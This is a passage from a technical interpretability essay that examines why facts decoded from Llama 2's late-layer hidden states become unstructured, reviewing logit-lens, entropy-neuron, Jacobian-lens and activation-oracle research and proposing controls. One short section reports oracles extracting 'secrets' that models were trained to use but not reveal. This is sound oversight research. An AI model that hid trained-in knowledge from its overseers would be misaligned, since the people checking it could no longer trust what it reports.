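Much of this evidence comes from the logit lens. A jump in its accuracy at a given layer may mean that the model computes the answer there, or that it converts an answer it already had into a form the output matrix can decode. Curth and colleagues found that family words became decodable at different depths in different model families, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen 2.5, although the architectures are similar. In Pythia, the decoded probability rose and fell across the layers. The researchers attribute the differences to training.

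Their fine-tuning experiments support this. When they retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the answers became readable at much earlier layers. When they used LoRA, a lighter method that trains small additional matrices, on only the attention blocks, the layer at which answers became readable hardly changed. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also found that fine-tuning left the decision layer in place, and took this as a sign that its position is a property of the architecture. But they tested only LoRA, and heavier training might well have moved it.

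The measures can also be erratic. By Hu and colleagues' KL criterion, one 1.5-billion-parameter model settles at layer 20 on everyday language, layer 24 on competition problems and layer 1 on school mathematics. Hu and colleagues call their logit-lens measures somewhat unstable.

DoLa, a technique for making answers more factual, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. Its inventors had tested it on the first Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models and found a clear benefit in Llama 1, some benefit in Pythia and almost none elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised Llama 1 7B's score from 26% to 32%, left Llama 2 7B's at 29% and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%. In the lens curves, correct and incorrect answers began to gain probability at the same layer,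 so comparing layers did little to separate them. A late-layer pattern in Llama 2, the main model in Bronzini and colleagues' experiment, may also be specific to its model family.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

In most of the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell once the answer became readable, then rose again in the final layers as probability moved away from the family words. The last layers of these models therefore do more than sharpen the prediction. Curth and colleagues suggest that the model is correcting overconfidence.

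A model can do this without reordering its candidates, by multiplying all the logits by the same number. Take the three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the first section:

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 (doubled) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 (halved) | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.47 |

The first token is the most likely one in every row, so if the model always picks the most likely token, it writes the same text in all three cases. If it samples, it picks another token 13% of the time in the top row and 49% of the time in the bottom row.

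*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of scaling to a few "entropy neurons" in the last MLP. These neurons have large output vectors that barely affect any logit directly, because they point in directions that the unembedding matrix W_U maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768. The neurons act through the final normalisation, which scales the whole state to a standard size. Suppose the last state has length 10 and gives the logits 2, 1 and 0. If an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, in one of these directions, the new state has length √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. After normalisation, the part that affects the logits is half as large as it would have been without the neuron, so the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0.

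To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average value, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had the same effect on the model's loss. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale frozen. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

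*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 Medium retrained to work without the non-linear part of its normalisation. Removing the three strongest entropy neurons from this version no longer made any difference. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Some of that increase could come from the retraining, which weakened the neurons even in a control model that kept its normalisation.

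Entropy neurons are most useful when the model is confident and wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. The second time, the model could predict nearly every token by copying, and its confidence rose sharply. One entropy neuron kept it from rising further. When they limited that neuron to its average activity during the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents the very large losses that come from near-certainty about a wrong token.

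The last layer also contains token frequency neurons, which move the distribution towards or away from how often each token appears in the training text. They shift each logit by a different amount, so, unlike pure scaling, they can change the order of the candidates.

The same layers can both sharpen and flatten the distribution. Suppression neurons remove candidates that don't fit, and entropy neurons limit the model's confidence in those that remain. Sharpening seems to be stronger in Lad and colleagues' averages over ordinary text, while flattening was stronger at the single answer position Curth and colleagues examined. Neither process requires further facts about the subject.

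### Do the last layers damage the answer?

The final layers generally do not make the next-token prediction worse. Training adjusts all the layers to improve the final prediction, so it would change a last layer that regularly made that prediction worse. In the multiple-choice results above, accuracy mostly held steady or rose after the decision layer. "Degrade" is the wrong word for what Bronzini and colleagues saw if it means that late layers spoil the model's own output.

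In some cases, though, accuracy falls in the late layers. On SuperGPQA, Llama-3.1-8B lost nine percentage points between its decision layer and its output, a net loss of nine questions out of 100. The model scored little better than chance on this dataset. Accuracy can also fall when the prompt contains false examples.

The final layers can also make a model's confidence less reliable in languages other than English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that in English, Llama 3's confidence matches its accuracy more closely as depth increases. In many other languages, the match is closest around layer 24 of 32 and then gets worse. The paper attributes this to the last layers specialising in English output.

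The most striking case is Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the models that Curth and colleagues tested. On stories with ten family relations, the logit lens found the right answer up to half the time at intermediate layers, but the final output was right only 10% of the time. Its top token was often a blank made of underscores. The model's developers had trained it for a chat format, but Curth and colleagues gave it plain text, and they suspect that this mismatch was partly to blame. If so, the last layers often replaced a readable right answer with output suited to a different kind of prompt.

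## Do late-layer states still carry the facts that middle layers carried?

The role of the last layers in an ordinary run suggests one possible explanation for the failed decodings. The late state at "Robin" in the Batman claim may mainly serve to predict the next word, perhaps "was". If so, nothing is wrong with the state, and the next word could be decoded from it well, but Bronzini and colleagues were trying to decode facts from it.

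The facts are in the middle layers because later positions may use them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before it has processed the words that show which fact is relevant. Attention heads at "of" then retrieve the sport from that position. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", so the late layers at "Jordan" could erase the basketball information, or they could leave it in the residual stream and add a larger vector.

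### Extracting attributes from GPT-J

The best evidence on how depth affects the decoding of facts comes from Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment with prompts like "The largest city in x". They kept only facts that GPT-J produced within 20 tokens when it read the prompt as ordinary text, so the model knew every fact in the test. For the source runs, they sampled five passages about each subject from Wikipedia articles and cut them to 20 tokens or fewer. This left 12 tasks with 1,453 data points.

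The Patchscope consistently beat a trained probe in early source layers and matched or beat it in middle ones. Nearly all the cases in which the probe won came from late layers. The standard deviation of the Patchscope's accuracy across source layers was 13.9 percentage points for naming a company's chief executive, but only 1.7 points for naming the phase of a substance (such as solid or liquid). With so little variation around a mean of 91.9%, late states must have worked about as well as early ones on the phase task. But that task was easier, because it has few possible answers and the scoring accepted the right word from any decoding layer.

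The decoding prompts in this experiment contained no in-context examples, so attention to examples can't explain why GPT-J's late states yielded fewer facts. It may not be needed to explain the similar decline in Llama 2. The two results are not quite the same, though, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted missing attributes, while Bronzini and colleagues counted broken formats, and a prompt like "The largest city in x" doesn't specify a format.

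Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the decline to training on next-token prediction, which shifts late states toward the next token and makes other attributes harder for the rest of the model to access. They cite a 2023 result by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, who approximated relations with linear maps, such as one that turns the state for Miles Davis into "trumpet". These maps worked less well in late layers unless the answer was also the next token in the text.

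Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested whether a Patchscope can recover the next token. The decoding prompt consisted of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and they inserted each state at the layer it came from. From layer 10 upward, in four models including Llama 2 13B, this method recovered the source run's next-token prediction better than the logit lens or a tuned lens did. Late states can therefore decode well even with a few-shot prompt, provided that the prompt is designed to recover the next token. But late states in this experiment passed through only the few remaining layers, whereas Bronzini and colleagues sent every state through the whole network.

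### Missing or out of reach

We can't tell from a failed decoding alone whether a fact is gone or merely unusable. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the fact is not necessarily lost but "may not be as easily accessible on the surface". A more flexible mapping, applied to the state before insertion, might recover it, but they left this for future work.

The late-layer results where the probe outperforms the Patchscope suggest that those states still carry some facts. Both methods read the same states, so if the probe can identify an athlete's sport and the Patchscope can't, the state presumably still contains something about the sport. But a probe can also score well by learning which answers are common. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes to predict the colours of objects, and the correct colour was among their top ten predictions more than 82% of the time.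 A control task showed that the probes relied on how often each colour occurred. The GPT-J probes could have had a similar advantage on tasks where a few answers dominate.

Nadaf also shows that a failed readout is weak evidence about what a state contains. The study used function vectors, which are average differences between states from prompts with worked examples and states from prompts without them. Adding such a vector to a state can make the model perform the task without any examples. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though the logit lens almost never had the right answer in its top ten at any layer of the unmodified run. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of those 10, so the state contained information that the model's output step could not decode. Every readout failed in the other five.

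In Nadaf's tasks, the answer was the next token, and the logit lens could decode it only around layers 28 to 32. In the GPT-J experiment, the attribute was usually not the next token in the source passage, and it was hardest to recover from late states. A shift toward next-token prediction would produce both results.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, followed this shift layer by layer in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their J-lens starts from the effect that a small change in one state has on the final states. With h(t, l) for the state at position t after layer l, and L for the last layer, they compute

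J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. Each derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, which gives the change in every entry of the final state per unit of change in every entry of the earlier one. The readout is then

softmax(W_U Norm(J(l) h(t, l)))

Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts picks out words that a state makes the model more likely to output across contexts. Including later positions lets the lens detect a word like "basketball" at "Jordan", even if the model doesn't output it until several words later.

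In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token inside "crookedly". At intermediate layers, the lens gave words such as "fruit" and "thoughts", and "orange" was the top token over a range of layers. In the final layers, it gave "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

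They call the middle band of layers a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which many brain processes share the information that is consciously accessible. In Sonnet 4.5 it runs from about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth. Four measurements change at its upper end:

| Measurement | What it captures | Within the band | In the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | how often the lens's top tokens include the model's own next-token prediction | rises slowly | jumps |
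| Excess kurtosis | how sharply the readout peaks on a few tokens | high | falls |
| Autocorrelation | how often the same top token recurs at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | peaks | falls back toward chance |
| Effective dimensionality | the share of dimensions needed to cover the lens's directions for all tokens | high | rises further |

Autocorrelation is the most relevant measure for decoding facts. A subject such as Batman stays relevant over many tokens, while the predicted next word changes at almost every token. The drop in autocorrelation therefore suggests that predictions for each position have replaced content that lasts across tokens.

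The method itself partly produces the jump in accuracy and the rise in dimensionality. At the last layer, a state affects only its own prediction, so the lens must return that prediction and take on the dimensionality of W_U. How late the change comes is the informative part. Gurnee and colleagues warn that all four measurements derive from the lens, so the bands could be artefacts of it. They also sampled only 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the boundaries look sharper than they are and leaves the 92% figure uncertain by about four points.

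One test of the workspace doesn't need the lens. It replaces a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings, then measures whether the state at that position is closer to what one country or the other would have produced. In early layers, the state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth through the last layer, it was nearly always close to one country. So the state at a country's name seems to register which country it is even after the lens has switched to the next word. But the test measures only where a state lies between two reference states. Those references could be very close together in the last layers, which would leave only a faint trace of the country.

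The lens also covers only a small part of each state. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for what a few of the lens's word directions can express together, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's states. The collapse onto the next word concerns this part, and the rest could still contain facts. The lens also leaves out concepts that have no token of their own, such as *The Killing Joke*.

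Information outside the J-space may be of little use to a model when it describes its state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its chosen item with the vector for another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, which holds about 6–7% of the vector's variance, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest. Much of the information a state contains about a concept can therefore have little effect on what the model reports. If late states keep their facts mainly outside the J-space, a decoding run would have trouble putting those facts into words. This experiment doesn't show that late states keep them there, because it concerned the workspace layers of an ordinary run.

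### Later work on the lens

Later analyses raise more doubts about the lens in early layers than in late ones. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) estimated that the lens's approximation error in Qwen3-8B shrinks toward the output, so this error is unlikely to explain the late switch to the next word. They also measured how strongly the state at each position affects the final state at that position and every later one. In late layers, the strongest effects were mostly on the same position, and therefore on the prediction of the token right after it. Csordás and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by skipping layers.

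Yan and colleagues also measured the run of layers leading up to the output in which the lens's top token already matched the true next token. The average was 0.94 layers. The count is zero wherever the model guesses wrong, so the average understates the run for predictable words, but it suggests that the lens's top token settles on the next word very late.

The lens can still miss some of what a state contains. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that it favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay steady across positions and contexts, so it could miss a fact that matters at only one position. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, changed how the derivatives are computed and found relevant concepts that the original lens had missed entirely. On older and much smaller models, the lens may have no advantage over the logit lens.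 *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it performed worse than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium.

The layer bands may not carry over to other models either. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* repeated the analysis on Qwen 3.6 27B and found four or five bands, some overlapping, where Gurnee and colleagues had found three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the range of 38–92% for Sonnet 4.5 and calls the lens's readouts in later layers uninformative because they collapse toward the output. "Uninformative" here applies to facts, since the readouts are still quite informative about the next word.

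### Reading from the middle

Some researchers now avoid the last layers when they want to know more than the next token. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a model's answer was to be wrong by measuring how far its state pointed toward words of doubt. They read the state two-thirds of the way through the network (layer 42 in Qwen3.5-27B) and combined this measurement with the entropy of the model's predictions. Across three models, a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one 71.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the best of twelve other methods. But they chose this depth based on Gurnee and colleagues' findings, so their success is not independent evidence against using the last layers.

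Direct comparisons between layers are more informative. Lad and colleagues' probes for word senses worked best well before the last layer. *Beyond the Final Layer* found that, for many languages, Llama 3's confidence was also best read well before the last layer. So some information is easier to read from earlier layers, but a probe that does worse on the last layer may still recover a good deal of it. None of these studies measured whether facts about a named person or thing disappear from the late states.

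### What the late sum would contain for Robin

Bronzini and colleagues inserted a sum of states, which makes a shift to next-token prediction more damaging. For the Robin claim, the middle-layer states at "Robin", "murdered", "Joker" and "book" add up to a muddled but recognisable subject. In the last layers, the four states should favour something like "was", "by", "in" and a full stop. Their sum mixes predictions for four places in the sentence, so even perfect decoding would recover little about Robin.

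This could also explain why the late states for all three printed claims end in nearly the same reply, since similar words follow nouns and verbs whatever the subject.

The version of the *BoJack Horseman* experiment that summed the states of every token is harder to explain. That sum includes states from the middle of the name, where the next token is another piece of "Bojack Horseman". If late states carry predictions that the decoding run can read, those states should have produced some mention of the series. Yet the output from layer 28 onward was the same stock reply as in the other versions. The other states in the sum may have obscured the name, or the decoding run may be unable to read a prediction inserted where it normally receives an embedding.

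The shift also can't explain Falcon-7B's well-formed statements about Rafael Nadal, or the poor decoding at layer 0, before any layer has started to predict anything.

### Does the timing fit?

| | First useful layers | Where the decline or switch begins |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded facts in Llama-2-7B | layer 5 (16% of depth) | layers 20–24 (62–75%) |
| J-lens workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 92% |

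In a 32-layer model, 92% of depth falls between layers 29 and 30. The decoded facts start to fail five to nine layers earlier, at relative depths where the J-lens still reveals abstract content in Sonnet 4.5. Bronzini and colleagues found over 90% unstructured output in layers 27 to 32, which is closer to the 92% point but still starts before it, at 84%.

However, the switch in the J-lens may be the wrong event to compare, because it marks the point where the next word takes over the readout, and preparation for that word starts much earlier. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction-building around the middle of the network, and in Sonnet 4.5 the lens's next-token accuracy rises slowly throughout the workspace. A growing prediction could make the facts harder to decode well before it dominates the state. A decline at 62–75% would then be plausible, but such a gradual process would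 also fit a decline almost anywhere in the upper half.

Differences between the models could also explain the gap. Llama-2-7B is much older than Sonnet 4.5, and the Qwen results suggest that the bands vary between models.

But the decoded facts also start much earlier than the J-lens workspace, at 16% of depth instead of 38%. If the model began computing the next word at an earlier depth, that would explain why the facts end early but not why they start early. The two methods may favour different layers. The J-lens replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map, which is most accurate near the output. Bronzini and colleagues inserted their states at the bottom of the network, which may work better for states that are still close to the embeddings. In that case, the insertion point would cause part of the decline, even if the later states still carried the facts.

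## Could the decoding method itself produce the unstructured text?

Llama 2's first layer normally receives only token embeddings. Bronzini and colleagues gave it a sum of hidden states, which it never received in training. The late-layer states may therefore have contained facts that the decoding run could not extract.

A state from layer 30 has different coordinates from an embedding, usually has a much larger norm, and was added to several other states before being decoded. The same is true of states from layer 10, which decoded well. Blaming the method therefore requires showing that at least one of these mismatches gets much worse between the middle and the end of the network.

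### Output coordinates at the input

The embedding matrix determines what each direction means at the network's input, and the unembedding matrix W_U determines what it means at the output. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so a final state that predicts "was" points partly along the embedding of "was". Llama 2 uses separate matrices, so its late states can clearly predict "was" without resembling the embedding of any word. The first layers of the decoding run may then be unable to use them.

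Research on activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states, provides some evidence that the bottom of the network is unusual. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that states at the first layer have very low cosine similarity to those at other layers. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) After that, similarity from one layer to the next stays fairly stable. They think this is why their oracles worked better when they added the state after the second layer. With Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the embedding instead did substantially worse, although they made no formal comparison.

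This finding only partly supports the idea that the decoding method produces the unstructured text. If the big change in coordinates happens at the first layer, then layers 10 and 30 both come after it. Inserting states at the input embedding was probably a poor choice for all of them, but that doesn't explain why the middle-layer states still decoded into structured text.

The coordinates would also have to keep drifting. In their 2025 paper on the Hyperdimensional Probe, Bronzini and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the states of adjacent layers. If each layer turned the state in a new direction, the correlation would fall to about 0.35 over ten layers and 0.12 over twenty. Small changes at each layer could therefore add up to a large difference between layers 10 and 30.

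### Length

Hidden-state vectors get longer with depth, and Ferrando and colleagues cite work that found exponential growth in several models. Across the layers it analysed, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a hundredfold rise for Llama 3.2 1B, from 9.26 to 941.86, but the second figure is doubtful because it is given for "layer 31" and the model has 16 layers. Bronzini and colleagues do not report the lengths of the vectors they inserted.

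*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a reason for the growth in the state's length. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the sum has a length of about √L after L layers. To overwrite the state, a layer must then add a vector of about that length, which after 31 layers is about 5.6 times the length of the first layer's vector. Late layers that still have an effect therefore add long vectors, which make the state longer still.

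Each block reads a normalised copy of the state but adds its output to the original, so the longer the state, the less an update of a given length can turn it. An update of length 5 can turn a state of length 100 by at most arcsin(5/100), or about 3 degrees.

| Length of the inserted state | Largest turn from one update of length 5 | Turn from 32 such updates, all at right angles to the state and to one another |
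|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30° | 71° |
| 100 | 3° | 16° |

The problem is probably worse in the lower layers of a real network than in this example. Ferrando and colleagues note that the matrices that write into the residual stream grow with depth at a similar rate to the states. A late state inserted at the input would therefore receive the smallest updates first, and the lower layers could hardly change it.

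*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) cites an argument, known as the "curse of depth", that the deeper blocks of models like Llama 2 can end up passing their input on almost unchanged. An oversized vector could have the same effect on the early blocks.

However, this only affects the state at "x" itself. Attention heads at later positions compute their keys and values from the normalised state, so they still receive its direction at full strength. The state's great length may do little harm if that direction is already readable, but if the early layers need to convert the state into coordinates that other heads can use, its great length prevents them from doing so. Length therefore seems more likely to worsen a coordinate mismatch than to ruin the output by itself.

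Later methods control for length. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the inserted vector v to the state h that is already at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

A state from layer 30 then arrives with no greater length than one from layer 10. Increasing the strength can still help, within limits. When Bauer and colleagues did so, their oracle's score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%. Karvonen and colleagues also describe an earlier method, by Julian Minder and colleagues, that steers a model by adding a vector to its states. This method worked best when the vector was strong enough to push the model close to incoherence. An even stronger vector would presumably produce nonsense regardless of what it contained.

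### Adding states together

Adding or averaging token vectors discards word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" produce the same result, as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. To measure how much information averaging loses, they split 500 single-token words into two pieces each, such as "air" and "port", and tried to identify the original word from the average of the pieces' J-lens directions. Across five models, the right word ranked first 23–67% of the time, compared with 98–99.8% for a vector taken from the model's processing of the two pieces in sequence.

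Bronzini and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by using only the last token of each noun and verb. But summing whole words has a second effect. Ferrando and colleagues note that the states of unrelated tokens tend to point in a similar direction, so they share a component.

Suppose four states each have length 10, with a shared part of length 8 and a part of length 6 specific to that word. When the states are summed, the shared parts add up to 32, while the individual parts, if they are unrelated, add up to about 12. The shared part's portion of the squared length rises from 64% to 88%, which makes the words harder to tell apart from those of any other claim.

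This would fit the nearly identical replies at the end of all three printed claims, but only if late states in Llama 2 resemble each other more than middle states do. If they don't, summing can't explain the decline, because the sums from the middle layers included just as many states.

Bronzini and colleagues tried inserting single tokens. Punctuation produced meaningless text, and the last token of the claim yielded information about a single word. They don't break these results down by layer, so it is unclear whether the late state at "Joker" would decode better alone than in a sum.

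Summing may play a different role at layer 0, where the inserted vector is a sum of ordinary embeddings. This vector is in the right coordinates and only moderately long, but the outputs were mostly unstructured. For the Robin claim, the reply mentioned a book called "robin", so the model had recovered some of the words. It may have apologised because that is how a chat model responds to a jumble of words. The late-layer outputs for that claim contain none of its words.

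### Changing where the state goes

The most direct evidence on the insertion layer comes from Ghandeharioun and colleagues' "largest city" experiment with GPT-J. The success rate was highest when the source and insertion layers were both early or middle layers. States from late source layers did worse, even though the experiment tried every insertion layer. If the only problem were that late states had been inserted too low in the network, inserting them at some higher layer should have fixed it.

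But higher insertion points have their own problem, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. If they insert a state at layer 20, the first 19 layers process the position as an ordinary letter "x". Later positions can attend to that letter in those layers, and the information they pick up from it remains after the insertion.

In one example, Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from Llama, had to describe "Paris Hilton", with each state inserted at the layer it came from. Over layers 1 to 6, the descriptions changed from a type of pasta to the hotel chain to the celebrity. From layer 7 onward, the model described the placeholder instead, for instance as a "variable representing any number of things or concepts".

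Inserting a late state at any depth in the GPT-J experiment therefore caused a problem. Layers near the bottom normally process a different kind of state. Near the top, the model had already processed the prompt with the letter "x" in it, and few layers remained to process the inserted state. The decline with source depth is consistent with a loss of facts, but it could also come from these insertion problems.

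Contamination can't explain the unstructured text from Llama 2. Bronzini and colleagues replaced the embedding itself, so no layer ever processed the letter "x".

A test on two-step questions suggests that the best insertion point may lie between these extremes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and used it to complete "The current CEO of". States from most source layers worked best when inserted at layers 6 to 16 of Vicuna 13B. The model answered 50% of the questions correctly with this method, compared with 19.6% without it. However, the test had only 46 questions, and an answer counted as correct if any pair of source and insertion layers produced it.

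### Converting the state first

Researchers can also convert the state before inserting it, instead of looking for a layer where it works unchanged. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this to move states between models of different sizes, from Vicuna 7B to 13B and from Pythia 6.9B to 12B. They used affine maps, as the tuned lens does, and learned them from 10,000 text samples.

On 2,000 further samples, the larger model recovered the smaller model's top next token up to about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. The best results came from layers at matching depths and from inserting states early in the larger model.

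If a linear map can translate between two separately trained models, one should also be able to translate between two layers of the same model, so a coordinate mismatch looks repairable. But the test measured only the next token, which late states are known to carry, so it doesn't show that a converted late state would yield facts about Robin.

### Training a model to read states

Another way to remove the mismatch is to train the decoder. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced this approach, called LatentQA, in 2024 by fine-tuning a model on questions and answers about inserted states. Karvonen and colleagues extended it to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and prediction of the words before or after the inserted states.

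The training made a clear difference. On seven sets of yes-or-no questions that were not part of the training, the untrained models did little better than chance, while the trained oracles did well. The states were the same, so the information had been there all along. (Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the untrained models mainly struggled with the format of the prompt.)

They also compared source layers. The "secrets" in the table are facts that researchers trained a model to use but not reveal, such as a word the user has to guess.

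| Source depth | Yes-or-no questions about a text | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | much worse | no result |
| 25% to 66% | consistently good | tested at 50% |
| 75% | still good | worse than at 50% |
| Above 75% | no result | no result |

Layer 24 is 75% of the way through Llama 2, and all three printed claims had already lost their format there. The oracles still answered questions at this relative depth, which suggests that the problem lay partly in how the states were read, and not only in what they contained. The comparison is loose because the models differ and a yes-or-no answer requires much less than a list of facts.

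The results for secrets instead suggest a real decline after the middle layers. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues found that the best single source layer in Qwen3-8B was layer 22, 62% of the way through the model, and that supplying layers 21 to 25 together worked even better. None of these results covers the last layers, where Llama 2's outputs were almost always unstructured.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modules together, one to turn a state into a text description and the other to rebuild the state from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more the training reinforces the description. According to Bauer and colleagues, this method scales the state by a fixed number and then replaces a token's embedding with it. Bronzini and colleagues inserted states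 at the same point, so a model can learn to read states there, even if it reads them badly without training.

### Who supplies the facts?

Like a Patchscope, a trained decoder may add facts from its own knowledge. In a related problem called text inversion, the decoder reconstructs the original text from the state and then answers as if it had read that text.

To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, with attributes such as favourite food and sport shuffled so that they couldn't be guessed from the name. The source prompt contained only the name. The oracles for open models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained decoding. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The decoders therefore recovered information that wasn't in the text, but they missed most of what the models had learned.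 The open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

Oracles also produce guesses when they lack the information to answer. Bauer and colleagues found that low agreement between repeated answers is a useful warning sign. On one task with a secret word, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Checking for agreement would also have been useful for the 2024 outputs.

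The Hyperdimensional Probe has a similar weakness. Bronzini and colleagues gave six models analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and took the last token's states from the middle layer through the final one. They grouped these states into five clusters and summed the cluster averages, since summing all the layers directly seemed to give a noisier result. The probe's network, which has 55–71 million parameters, found the missing word (here "peso") from that sum 83% of the time.

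The network did depend on the states. When Bronzini and colleagues scrambled its input, its output had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the correct vector, compared with 0.89 for the best model with normal input. A trained network can therefore extract content from a sum that includes late layers. But the sum also includes middle layers, and the missing word is the next token, which late states should contain anyway.

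More seriously, the test used the same word pairs as the training, in different sentences, so the network could have learned to answer "peso" whenever a state indicated Mexico. Bronzini and colleagues argue that overlap between the pairs limits this memorisation, because a word like "Australia" goes with "Canberra" in one analogy and "English" in another.

### Controls

Bronzini and colleagues ran none of the controls that would help determine whether the unstructured text comes from the decoding method or the states themselves. Each control changes one part of the decoding run and keeps the rest the same.

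| Change | Mismatch it tests | Result that would implicate the method |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the late sum to the length of an ordinary embedding | length | facts about the claim return |
| Apply a learned map from the late layer to an earlier one | coordinates | facts about the claim return |
| Insert a single late state | summing | facts about that word return |
| Insert a random vector as long as the late sum | unfamiliar input of any kind | the same stock reply or Beatles text appears |
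| Insert the state at the layer it came from | coordinates and length | facts about the claim return |

Rescaling is the easiest check because it takes one line of code. If the text stays unstructured after rescaling, though, the decoding method could still be the cause, since the coordinates may be wrong.

The learned map needs more care, because a powerful enough map could add facts that the late states don't contain. A safer approach would be to train an affine map on ordinary text, without any questions or answers, to predict a token's middle-layer state from its late state. Researchers could then test the map on people and events that its training text never mentioned. If the decoded text included facts about them, the late states must have contained at least enough information to identify the subject.

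The random vector would show what the decoding run does when it receives nothing meaningful. If the random vector produced the stock reply as often as the late states do, the reply would not be evidence of anything specific to late layers. That result wouldn't prove that the late states are empty, because the model may respond the same way to a vector with no content and to one it can't decode. Late sums from unrelated claims would be a useful second comparison, since they have realistic coordinates as well as the right length.

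Matching the two layers removes most of the mismatch but brings back placeholder contamination. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest reducing this contamination by inserting states at several layers at once. Another option is to stop later positions from attending to "x" below the insertion point. With either option, a state inserted at layer 30 of 32 still has only two layers left to influence the answer.

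Comparing models would avoid some of these complications. States lengthen much less in Gemma-2-2B than in Qwen3-8B-Base. If length is a large part of the problem, Gemma's states should stay readable into later layers than Qwen's, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

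## Does the evidence show attention moving to the in-context examples?

The only direct evidence for a shift in attention is one appendix figure by Bronzini and colleagues, which shows attention matrices across the layers of a run. Each matrix has a row for each position that gathers information, a column for each position it can gather from, and attention weights as entries. Bronzini and colleagues report a "slight concentration" on the examples in the final layers but do not quantify it.

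### Which run, and which layer?

The appendix heading labels the matrices as belonging to the decoding prompt, but the figure's caption uses the symbol for the source prompt. The caption also mentions a given input claim, which fits the source prompt better, since the decoding prompt has an "x" where the claim would be. If the caption is right, the figure can't show attention moving to The Beatles, because the source prompt doesn't mention them.

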